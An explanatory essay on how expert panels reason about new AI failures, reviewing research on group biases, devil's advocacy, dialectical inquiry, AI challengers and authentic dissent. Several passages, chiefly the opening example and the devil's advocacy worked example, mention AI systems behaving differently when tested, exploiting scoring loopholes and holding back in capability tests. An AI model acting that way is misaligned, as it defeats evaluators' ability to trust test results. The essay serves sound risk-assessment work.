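# Discussion rules for groups assessing new kinds of AI failure

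## How threat-model groups work and how discussion goes wrong

A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about: who or what causes it, by which steps, and under which conditions. The harms considered for advanced AI often have no precedent, so experts can't build these accounts from accident records. Companies, government bodies and research institutes instead ask groups of experts to work them out, and the experts disagree, sometimes sharply. Psychologists, intelligence analysts and forecasters have proposed rules for helping such groups reason better, most of them before anyone thought of applying them to AI. Whether a rule works depends on the group's task and on what tends to go wrong in discussion.

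Suppose that a company tests a new AI system for dangerous abilities, finds none and releases it, and that a criminal then uses the system for the kind of cyberattack the tests should have caught. A threat model of this harm would have to include the causes (the criminal and the system), the steps from the test to the attack, and the conditions, such as nobody watching how customers use the system after release. It would probably contain several failure paths, each a sequence of steps that leads to the harm. On one path, the system behaves differently in tests from how it behaves in real use. On another, it exploits a loophole in the scoring, so a good score no longer means what the company thinks it means. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, says that both kinds of behaviour have become more common.

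### Three tasks

A group working on this example has three tasks. It lists failure paths, including those that would occur to only one member. It explains existing evidence, such as the clean test result, which fits both a harmless system and one that behaves well only when tested. It also estimates how likely each path is over a stated period.

Risk managers already separate some of this work into stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 in placing risk identification before risk analysis. An organisation first looks for sources of risk and the events they might lead to, then gathers information and works out how severe and likely those events are. The scheme has no separate stage for explaining evidence, which falls mostly within the analysis.

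The separation matters because groups are good at some kinds of work and poor at others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reviewed the experiments in *Group Judgments* (2005). People who come up with ideas together do far worse than people who work alone and then have their ideas combined, apparently because discussion discourages novelty. Groups tend to beat individuals on brainteasers and crosswords, since members pool what they know and catch each other's mistakes. On numerical estimates, such as the number of beans in a jar, groups do about as well as their average member and worse than their best one.

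Brainstorming, solving puzzles and guessing the number of beans in a jar only roughly resemble listing, explaining and estimating. The match is weakest for puzzles, because people recognise the answer to a crossword clue on sight, which they can't do with the true explanation of a clean test result. Still, the pattern suggests that a rule may help one task and not another. Making members work alone for the first hour should lengthen the list of paths, but it would help less with explaining, where the gain comes from members correcting each other.

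### How discussion goes wrong

In *Four Failures of Deliberating Groups*, Sunstein and Hastie (2008) trace bad group judgments to two sources: members treat what others say as evidence, and they worry about their reputations. Either can make a person keep quiet about something the group needs to know.

Shared-information bias is the tendency of groups to discuss what all members already know and neglect what only one knows. Probability explains much of it. A fact that four people know goes unmentioned only if all four fail to raise it, whereas a fact that one person knows goes unmentioned if that person fails to raise it. If each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of raising any fact they know, the group hears the common fact 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴) and the private fact 30 per cent of the time. According to Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) in *Information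 Sampling and Group Decision Making*, common facts lose this advantage as the group uses them up, but many discussions end too early for this to help. They found that members compare preferences, mention mainly the facts that support their own, and lose interest in new information once they agree.

Both of Sunstein and Hastie's sources contribute to conformity with a majority, because a person who hears five colleagues agree has some reason to think they are right and some reason to avoid a quarrel. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat among five confederates, who gave a wrong answer to a question about the length of a line on six of ten trials. Participants went along with the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent when they earned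 money for correct answers. On political opinions, the conformity rate was 38 per cent. Payment may not help at all on hard questions, which surely include those about an unprecedented AI failure. Franzen and Mader cite an earlier experiment, with only 90 participants, in which payment reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. Rank has a similar effect to numbers. Sunstein reports that members tend to defer to a recognised authority in the room, and that low-status members speak less and have less influence.

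People anchor on the first number spoken because they start from it and adjust too little, even when it has no bearing on the question. Sunstein imagines an experimenter who asks people to guess how many jelly beans are in a jar of 800 and happens to mention that she is asking 250 people. The guesses will probably be too low. In the experiments reported in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, groups resisted an anchor better than individuals on matters of fact, but showed just as much bias on probability estimates, which are what a threat-model group has to produce. *The anchoring-bias in groups* reports three studies in which cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors, but less so when they had to account for how they reached their decision. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) presents a formal model of boundedly rational agents in which the group's consensus depends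 on the order of speaking.

Drift to extremes, or group polarization, means that a group that leans one way before discussion ends up leaning further that way afterwards. Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) calls this a "striking empirical regularity". One explanation is that a group with a leaning can produce more arguments for that side, so members hear new reasons for what they already thought. Something similar happens on three-judge panels in US federal appeal courts, where Republican appointees vote far more conservatively when they sit with two other Republican appointees, and Democratic appointees vote far more liberally when they sit with two other Democratic appointees. By the same process, a panel of people worried about AI and a panel of sceptics might finish further apart than they began. Discussion does not reliably make groups careful. *A meta-analysis of whether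 groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* pooled 33 articles from a literature with mixed findings and found an overall tendency towards riskier choices.

Members rarely notice any of this. Sunstein found that discussion narrows the spread of opinion and makes people more confident, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

### The hidden-profile experiment

Psychologists use the term hidden profile for a decision in which the best choice is visible only if members pool what each alone knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, ran the original experiment. Students at Miami University read about three invented candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. The experimenters wrote 16 facts about each candidate and gave Candidate A twice as many good points as either rival. In some groups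 every member read everything. In others the experimenters dealt out the facts so that the group still held all of them between its members, but each member got a slanted selection. They did this in two versions, one of which looked like this:

| Facts in favour / neutral / against | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the group as a whole | 8 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 / 4 |
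| Read by each member | 2 / 4 / 4 | 4 / 5 / 1 | 1 / 8 / 1 |

B looked best to each member on their own. If each of the four had mentioned the two good points about A they had read, the group would have had all eight. Stasser and Titus had even told the students that other members might have different information.

Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members. Discussion made things worse. In the version shown in the table, support for B rose from 61 per cent of members before the discussion to 75 per cent after it. When Stasser and Titus asked members to write down what they remembered, the facts that were better remembered after discussion were the winner's good points, which most groups had known from the start.

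In the other version, half of each group leaned towards B and half towards C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to draw out more facts, but it did not. Of these groups, 12 per cent chose A, against 24 per cent in the version without the split, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later experiments have found more benefit from disagreement. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, and in each of them at least two members had happened to favour A before the discussion.

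As Stasser and Titus point out, "best" here means only the choice that the group's combined facts support. The experimenters knew which choice that was because they had written the facts.

### What 72 studies found

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and over 17,000 people. Teams that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Sharing facts that only one member held predicted performance more strongly (0.50) than general openness did (0.32). Even so, teams in hidden-profile experiments spent much more of their discussion on what everyone already knew.

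In the study, information sharing predicted performance best on hidden profiles with a correct answer (0.53, against 0.36 or 0.37 for other kinds of task), though the margins of error overlap. Teams shared more when someone could demonstrate that an answer was right. The bias towards common facts was stronger on matters of judgment than on problems with a demonstrable answer (0.86 against 0.62), though the higher figure rests on only four results. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009), a press account of the study, went beyond these findings in telling readers that groups perform better on problems where a correct answer exists.

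Simply believing that a question has an answer may change how people discuss it. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. According to Greitemeyer and colleagues, groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve it showed less of the bias than groups that believed they did not. A chair can at least try to ask questions that have an answer, such as what happened in a particular test run, rather than how worried everyone is.

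Teams shared more information when their members resembled one another and when more of them could have found the right answer alone. Teams of dissimilar specialists shared less, even though they have the most to gain from pooling what they know. A panel with a security engineer, a biologist and a machine-learning researcher is such a team.

### Why AI threat models are hard cases

A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. An insurer estimating the chance of a house fire can start from last year's fires. A panel estimating the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe has no comparable cases to count, so its members have little to weigh against the first number anyone says aloud.

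Feedback is also slow. Experimenters can tell students within the hour whether they picked the right candidate, but a panel's estimate about the next ten years may go unchecked for ten years, and until then nobody learns which members reason well. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early may lock in measures that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed.

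Disagreements about AI can also be large. AI experts have put the chance of an AI catastrophe several times higher than superforecasters have. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues thought AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. The same month, Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on the most advanced systems and blamed the speed of technical change.

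Averaging everyone's opinion does not by itself make a group accurate. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that if each member is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and members judge independently, a majority vote becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows. It becomes nearly certain to be wrong if each member is more likely to be wrong. Sunstein reports that when someone asked University of Chicago law faculty for the weight of the fuel that powers a space shuttle, the median guess was 200,000 pounds and the mean, because of one extreme answer, was over 55 million. The correct answer is four million. AI experts disagree about how much their own judgments resemble such uninformed guesses.

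### Discussion rules and constrained challenge

A discussion rule is an instruction that sets who speaks or writes, when, in what form, and how the others must reply. For example, a rule might require everyone to write down a probability before anyone speaks, and then require whoever gave the highest and the lowest to explain their reasons.

Greitemeyer and colleagues list several simple rules that failed to reduce shared-information bias: telling members to collect all the facts before stating a preference, holding them accountable for the decision, and warning them that their information differs. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups tend to share more information when their discussions are structured. These findings are compatible because structure can bring out more facts of every kind without reducing the advantage of facts that every member already knows.

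Greitemeyer and colleagues then tested a more demanding rule. Each member of a three-person group had to argue for one of three options, whatever they believed, and the members swapped options during the discussion so that everyone argued for all three. These groups raised more facts, both common and private, than groups that talked freely, and they raised more and more private facts over four successive tasks. Their decisions did not improve significantly with practice. Getting a group to share more information is therefore weak evidence that a rule has improved its decisions.

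That procedure is an example of constrained challenge, meaning disagreement that the rules both require and limit, for example by role, timing or form. "Constrained challenge" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The nearest terms in the research literature, "dialectical techniques" and "contrived dissent", refer to disagreement that people act out, but a rule can also let people voice disagreement they really feel.

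Six methods for testing a group's views have advocates. One is to assign a challenger, such as a devil's advocate, to argue against the group's favoured view whatever the challenger believes. A second is to rely on authentic dissent from people who actually disagree. In a pre-mortem, the group assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. In analysis of competing hypotheses, members rate each item of evidence against every rival explanation. A fifth method is to collect separate estimates before discussion, often by the Delphi method of repeated anonymous rounds with feedback. Researchers have already used Delphi with 272 experts. In adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find questions or tests that would change their views.

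## The case for assigned challengers

The best-known assigned challenger is the devil's advocate, who takes the opposing side because the rules require it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official's job was to argue against candidates for sainthood. In management research, the main alternative is dialectical inquiry, in which the group debates its plan against one built on opposite assumptions. Researchers have studied these methods since 1969, mostly on business plans, and have recently begun to give the challenger's job to AI systems.

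### Why make doubt a duty?

People often keep doubts to themselves because the whole group benefits when someone speaks up, but only the speaker suffers for it. Suppose a panel of five is about to approve a mistaken analysis. Catching the mistake would be worth 20 points to each member, or 100 to the group, but whoever pointed it out would lose 30 through awkwardness and lost goodwill. That person would end up 10 points worse off, so nobody speaks up, and the group misses out on 100 points to spare one member a loss of 30.

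Disagreeing is harder for some members than for others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, describe a junior person in a group with several seniors who control rewards. The junior agrees in public but still disagrees in private, which social psychologists call compliance. The seniors then take the agreement as a sign that they are right.

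Advocates of assigned challengers argue that when the chair has asked someone to object, colleagues can't easily treat the objection as disloyalty, and a challenger who stays silent looks like they are failing to do the job. The assignment should also help when nobody has a doubt yet, because the challenger has to look for one. Most versions also require the group to answer the challenger's objections.

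The argument has some weak points, several of which Lee and colleagues list. A challenger who is acting may argue without conviction and may still annoy powerful colleagues. They also can't represent doubts that other members haven't told them about. Other experiments have compared role-played and sincere disagreement, and these belong with the case for real dissent.

### Devil's advocacy, step by step

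Details vary, but in its usual form devil's advocacy has four steps:

1. Half of the group writes down a recommendation, with the facts and assumptions behind it.
2. The other half, or one person, reads this and writes a critique. The critique covers everything that seems wrong with the recommendation and the reasons for not adopting it, but offers no alternative.
3. The first half answers the critique and revises the recommendation.
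4. The two sides repeat the exchange until both can accept the result.

These rules allow the challenger to object but limit when and how. The challenger can't interrupt while colleagues are still forming a view, has to criticise what is written, and stops once the group has dealt with the objections.

Suppose the company from the earlier example is about to release another model, and its panel has written: "This model is too weak to cause serious harm on its own." The panel's reasons are that the model gave up on long tasks, got stuck without human help and found no new security flaws in software. The advocate raises four objections. The testers stopped every run after two hours. They ran one copy of the model, although a customer could run thousands. The model may have recognised the tests and held back. And the phrase "on its own" leaves out a criminal who would supply the help the model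 lacked.

The panel now has to produce evidence or change the claim. It might run the tests again for two days and find that the model gets no further, which answers the first objection. It may have no evidence on the others. An honest revision might read: "One copy, running for two days without human help, failed every task that we think serious harm would require. We have not tested several copies together, or a copy with a skilled helper, and we can't rule out that the model held back." This is much less reassuring than the original sentence, but it shows the company which tests to run next.

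### Dialectical inquiry, step by step

Dialectical inquiry also begins with half the group writing a recommendation and its assumptions. As well as criticising these, the other half writes down the opposite of each important assumption and uses the same facts to build a second recommendation on those opposites. The two halves present and debate their cases. The whole group then decides which assumptions survived and writes a new recommendation based only on those.

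For the claim about the weak model, the two lists might look like this:

| The panel's assumption | The opposite assumption |
|---|---|
| Serious harm takes a long series of difficult steps | Serious harm can come from easy steps repeated thousands of times |
| One copy of the model works on the task | Many copies divide the task between them |
| The tests showed the most that the model can do | With better tools or more time, the model can do much more |

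The second half would conclude that the model *can* cause serious harm on its own if someone runs enough copies, and might recommend a cap on the number of copies per customer. In the debate, the testers might show that they had already used the best tools available, so the panel's third assumption would hold. If nobody can defend the first two, the final version has to say that a single copy is probably safe to release, but that the number of copies needs a cap until someone tests large numbers of them.

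Here the panel has found a new failure path (many copies doing easy things) as well as a list of faults. This is the main argument for dialectical inquiry over devil's advocacy. The management scholar Richard Mason, who published the first study of dialectical inquiry in 1969, worried that an advocate who only attacks will leave managers with a damaged plan and no replacement.

The opposite of a wrong assumption can also be wrong. A debate over one copy of a model versus many could take the whole afternoon without anyone asking whether a thief might steal the model and remove its safeguards. Devil's advocates can object to anything, including what both sides of such a debate take for granted.

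### What happened in the experiments

In most of the experiments, the experimenters give groups a business case and a procedure to follow, and judges score the groups' written recommendations. So "quality" usually means the judges' opinion of a plan that nobody carried out.

The choice of comparison also matters. Some experimenters compared the two methods with consensus, in which members talk until they reach a decision everyone can accept. Others used an "expert" condition, in which people get advice from a planner and nobody challenges it. The expert condition is rather easy to beat, because almost any second look at the advice might help.

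Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus. Groups that used either form of challenge produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus groups, and the dialectical groups had the best assumptions. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

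Two of the same researchers then studied managers. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning use the procedures repeatedly. Both kinds of challenge again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, this time with no difference between the two. Members of the challenge groups said they had rethought their own assumptions more than members of the consensus groups did, and they again accepted their group's decision less.

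As the managers gained experience with the three approaches, they made better decisions, questioned their assumptions more, reacted more favourably and finished sooner. Greitemeyer and colleagues' result for rotating advocacy was less encouraging, with no significant improvement in decisions over four tasks. The managers' improvement also means that a panel that meets once will be using the procedure when it is slowest and least effective.

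#### Which method is better?

Researchers have argued for decades about how well devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry work. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) pooled the existing studies statistically to settle the dispute, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review that had summarised the same studies in words. Schwenk's second meta-analysis, in 1990, found devil's advocacy more effective than the expert approach.

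*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, than groups that used dialectical inquiry or worked from an expert's advice. This is a little surprising, since only dialectical inquiry forces a group to write a second plan. One possible reason is that a group with two finished plans treats them as the only choices, while a group whose plan has just been criticized has to look for another.

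Some of the groups met in person and others worked by computer. The computer groups considered more solutions and liked the process better, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. Panels that work partly in writing, as many expert panels do, might see similar results.

Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups working on a messy planning problem. They sorted people by cognitive complexity, which is roughly the ability to see an issue from several angles and connect them. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer over their plans. But when all the members were low in cognitive complexity, devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations and less equal participation than in the other groups. Each of the four combinations of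 method and member type had only about six groups.

The finding on assumptions is the reverse of the 1986 one. It would be unwise to pick a method on the strength of either.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies published since Mason's and found that which method did better depended on the kind of research. Case studies and field studies of organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while devil's advocacy did better in experiments. Most of the experimental groups were made up of students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers with real leaders in the room. Fjermestad considers the lack of leadership in the experiments a serious gap.

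The experiments probably deserve more weight on the narrow question of which method works better, because a case study can't show what the same managers would have decided without the method. But the gap that Fjermestad describes matters for AI companies, where the person who chairs a panel on a new model may also want to release it. Student experiments provide very little evidence about how well a devil's advocate works in front of that person.

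#### An experiment with a right answer

Hidden-profile tasks have a correct answer, unlike business cases that ask for a plan. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) used one in *Uncovering hidden profiles* to compare devil's advocacy with free discussion. They knew of no earlier study of devil's advocacy in groups whose members started with different information.

The groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions. This is some of the most useful evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the group's prose. Waddell and colleagues add that the benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden, as similar experiments with advocacy techniques suggest. A panel on unprecedented AI failures could well be in that position, with each specialist holding a fact whose importance only another specialist would see.

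The groups with a devil's advocate also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction as opposed to disagreement about the task. The researchers thought that this might make the decision harder to put into practice, and recommended the technique only for teams already used to criticising each other's ideas constructively. The two Schweiger studies also found lower acceptance, so this is a fairly consistent drawback. It matters less for a panel that writes one report and disbands than for a safety team that has to spend the following year monitoring the model on the basis of a decision half of its members resent.

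In the experiments, on tasks that ask for a plan or a choice, groups that have to answer a challenge usually do better than groups that simply talk until they agree. This doesn't show that a challenger would make a threat model more accurate. Judges scoring a written analysis can see whether it deals with the obvious objections, and a group that has just answered a critique will have dealt with them, so the scores could overstate how much the analysis improved. For a failure that has never happened, the judges would also have to come from the same pool of experts who disagree about the threat.

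### AI systems as the challenger

An AI challenger has no career or friendships to risk by speaking up, and it can take part in every meeting. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested one with 48 people in 12 groups. Lee's team published a larger study in October 2026, covering 96 people in 24 groups. The later study almost certainly includes the 12 earlier groups, because the average safety score of junior members who worked with the AI challenger is 4.08 in both papers, with the same spread. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence.

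Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who talked in an online chat. They had 20 minutes for each of two rounds, one to choose a person to promote and another to choose a contractor. The experimenters told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to prove their worth with bold choices, so that the junior would usually disagree with the seniors. The seniors also had a say in whether the junior got a bonus.

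Every group did one round without AI. In the other round, 12 of the groups had an AI devil's advocate, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rules for it were quite specific:

- It posted after every eight messages, so that each person had time to give an opinion and answer someone else's.
- It first summarised the majority view, then showed some sympathy for that view and asked a question that pointed the other way.
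- A filter compared each new post with earlier ones and blocked repeats.

The remaining 12 groups had the same AI challenger, but the junior could secretly send it messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Because the AI also produced its own objections, the seniors couldn't tell that a colleague was behind any of them. The researchers expected this protection to make juniors feel safer.

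The table gives the estimated change in the juniors' experience compared with the round without AI. The ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Junior members | AI objections only | AI objections and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of safety in speaking up | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| Feeling of being marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |
| Sense of influence on the group | +0.43 | −1.24 |
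| Characters typed | −28 | +130 |

When the AI objected by itself, juniors felt less marginalised and were happier with the outcome. Changes in how safe and influential they felt, and in how much they typed, were small enough to be chance. Several people said the atmosphere was more open, and one junior was relieved not to be the only person who stood out. With the relay, juniors felt less safe and less influential. They typed more, from a baseline of about 560 characters, but sent no more messages than before, and the increase in typing was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that the relay raised participation.

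The interviews help explain why the relay went wrong. Seniors often paid no attention to the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one of them said. Juniors lost nothing when the group ignored the AI's own objections, but when it ignored their opinions as rephrased by the AI, they knew the ideas were theirs. They also had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to speak, and the conversation could have moved on by then. Each column of the table covers only 12 juniors, all Korean, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain even where the direction looks clear.

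#### Nobody measured the decisions

Neither study measured whether the groups decided well. Participants rated how satisfied they were with the decision and how feasible it seemed, and there was no correct option to check it against. In the larger study, the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time, and the AI challenger left decisions largely unchanged.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring decision quality. In the Schweiger experiments, the consensus groups were the most satisfied but made the worst decisions. If an AI challenger makes everybody more comfortable, satisfaction data can't show whether it is helping junior members or raising objections so gently that nobody has to take them seriously.

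The AI version also left out half of the traditional procedure, the requirement that the group answer the devil's advocate's critique. The seniors in these chats could scroll past the AI's objections. Lee and colleagues suggest some repairs, such as asking each member for a short reply to the AI's objection, or having members rate their confidence again before they vote. These would be easy to add and would bring the AI version closer to the procedure that did well in the older experiments.

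GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger and would raise better objections. Better objections might not help much with people who ignore a message because it is labelled as coming from an AI. Some participants thought they would have listened more closely if the same words had come from a person. A panel could easily test this by having a human member read the AI's critique, choose the points worth making and present them.

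### Can AI critics tell which objections matter?

If a challenger raises forty objections to a threat model and three are important, the group has to work out which three. On a safety question this sorting is the hard part, and there is some direct evidence on how well AI systems do it.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals in answer to research questions, and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had a clear and confident preference, and a model has to pick the one they preferred.

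The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would make the same choice 77 per cent of the time. Most of the other models scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, someone who guessed throughout would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best score is at the edge of what luck could produce. The margin of error on each score is about ten points either way, too wide to rank the models against each other.

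The 77 per cent figure makes the human standard look more reliable than it is. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement on strongly felt judgments was 68 per cent, and dropping the close calls raised it further. Baig and colleagues compared researchers from different pairs, so the increase isn't only the result of partners persuading each other. Some of the early disagreements were over how well a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal.

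In the comments under *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, the version of the study on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling their answers and the models had not. One of the study's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but doubted that having models imitate such a discussion was the right fix. Another reader thought that both the researchers and the models had been too rushed, with people spending perhaps ten minutes on a proposal.

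The right answer in each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred, but nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful research. A model that disagreed with the researchers for good reasons would lose marks. Agreement with experts may even be the wrong thing to reward in a devil's advocate, since the point of having one is to hear what the experts wouldn't have said.

AI systems do much better when the job is to find faults in a finished piece of work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews by well-paid human experts, chosen because editors and authors had thought them unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. They also describe two smaller comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles at the medical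 journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

The political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar division within a single test in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than those published by a leading scholar in the field, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

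The devil's advocate's written critique is close to a peer review, so a panel could reasonably give its draft threat model to a current AI model and ask for everything that is wrong with it. Deciding which objections would change the conclusion is closer to what TASTE measures, and for now the panel should do that itself. One approach suggested by that study is to write down a judgment alone, then discuss it with one other person before settling on an answer.

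## The case for real dissent

A devil's advocate doesn't have to believe the objections they raise. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this is the method's main weakness. She argues for authentic dissent instead, and her experiments suggest that sincere and assigned objections have different effects even when the words are the same.

### Why sincerity might matter

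In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article for the magazine *Spirituality & Health*, Nemeth argues that dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong, though most people tolerate dissenters because they might be right. When a colleague sincerely disagrees and keeps disagreeing, people start to wonder whether they have missed something. They look for information on both sides and consider options that nobody has proposed yet.

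She thinks role-play doesn't do this, because the majority can't tell what the advocate believes and can't hope to change the mind of someone who is acting. Instead, the majority rehearses its own reasons and becomes more attached to them.

The majority has some excuse for this. Suppose a panel member with no assigned role objects to 60 per cent of bad analyses and 20 per cent of good ones. If half of all analyses are bad, her objection raises the chance that the analysis is bad from 50 to 75 per cent, before anyone considers her argument. An advocate objects to every analysis, so the objection itself leaves the chance at 50 per cent, and only the content of the argument can change it.

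### The same words from two kinds of dissenter

Nemeth and her students published two experiments in 2001. In one, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ranged from $1–$75,000 to more than $525,000. Nemeth had picked a case on which people favour low sums, and every participant chose less than $150,000.

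A program supplied the comments that each participant read from the other three people. Two of these people agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or made exactly the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers sorted these thoughts by which side they favoured and by whether they were the participant's own or a paraphrase of something on the screen.

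People who had faced the sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their initial position, although the method is meant to do the opposite.

One possible explanation is that participants didn't know what the advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with a management problem that groups of four discussed by computer for eight rounds. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections every time, in one of four roles:

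- a sincere dissenter
- an advocate whose real opinion nobody knew
- an advocate who, as everyone knew, really agreed with the majority
- an advocate who, as everyone knew, believed the objections

Participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than the rest. The kind of advocate people had faced made no difference on any measure.

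The sincere dissenter and the advocate who believed the objections typed the same words, and everyone knew that both held the view. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play devil's advocate, and that request was enough to remove the benefit. A well-meaning chair could easily make this mistake. If a panel member thinks that a release is dangerous and the chair replies, "Good, you can be our devil's advocate," the member's colleagues may start to discount what she says.

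Nemeth's article gives neither sample sizes nor average scores for the two experiments, so it shows which way the effects went but not how large they were. The participants wrote their thoughts and solutions alone, so the experiments don't show that a group with a sincere dissenter makes a better decision.

### What groups choose to read

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real and assigned dissent in groups whose members talked to each other. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option, and in others one member had chosen differently. Some groups used a devil's advocate.

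*Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) describes a kind of experiment that tests what a group chooses to read after making a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. The experimenters offer the group further material, such as experts' evaluations, with a short statement of which side each one takes. A group that mostly asks for material supporting its own decision shows confirmation bias.

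In *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* (2001), Frey and Schulz-Hardt report that a devil's advocate reduces confirmation bias, but less than a member who really disagrees. They also found more bias in groups with a directive leader, which is a concern for a panel whose chair wants to release the model.

Confidence seems to be an important part of the explanation. Kerschreiter and colleagues formed groups of three people who already agreed, then told some groups they would have to justify their decision in an essay and others that they would have to rebut counterarguments in a written debate. Among 41 groups of German school students, those expecting to write an essay asked for about 1.5 more supporting than opposing articles on average, while those expecting a debate showed no clear preference. But 44 groups of trainee sergeants, deciding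 whether Germany should have a professional army, favoured their own side whichever task they expected, requesting 2.3 supporting articles and 0.9 opposing ones. A further experiment confirmed that the difference depended on confidence, as moderately confident groups looked at the other side when they expected a debate, but very confident groups did not.

This suggests an easy rule for a company's risk panel, which is to tell members at the start that a critic will review their finished analysis and that they will have to reply. It probably won't help a panel that is already certain.

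### Disagreement when nobody is right

Nemeth's claim that dissent helps even when it is wrong needs to be tested on a task with a correct answer. Stasser and Titus's 1985 experiment used such a task, and disagreement did not help. But they had tried to create disagreement by giving group members different facts, and by a later count at most 15 of their 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions.

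Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided this problem by asking people for their opinions before putting them into groups. Students read about four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided up the facts so that C looked worse than the rest to anyone reading alone. Each student then named a favourite, and the researchers formed groups of three with the combinations of opinions they wanted. The 135 groups in the final analysis did as follows:

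| Opinions before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and none favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
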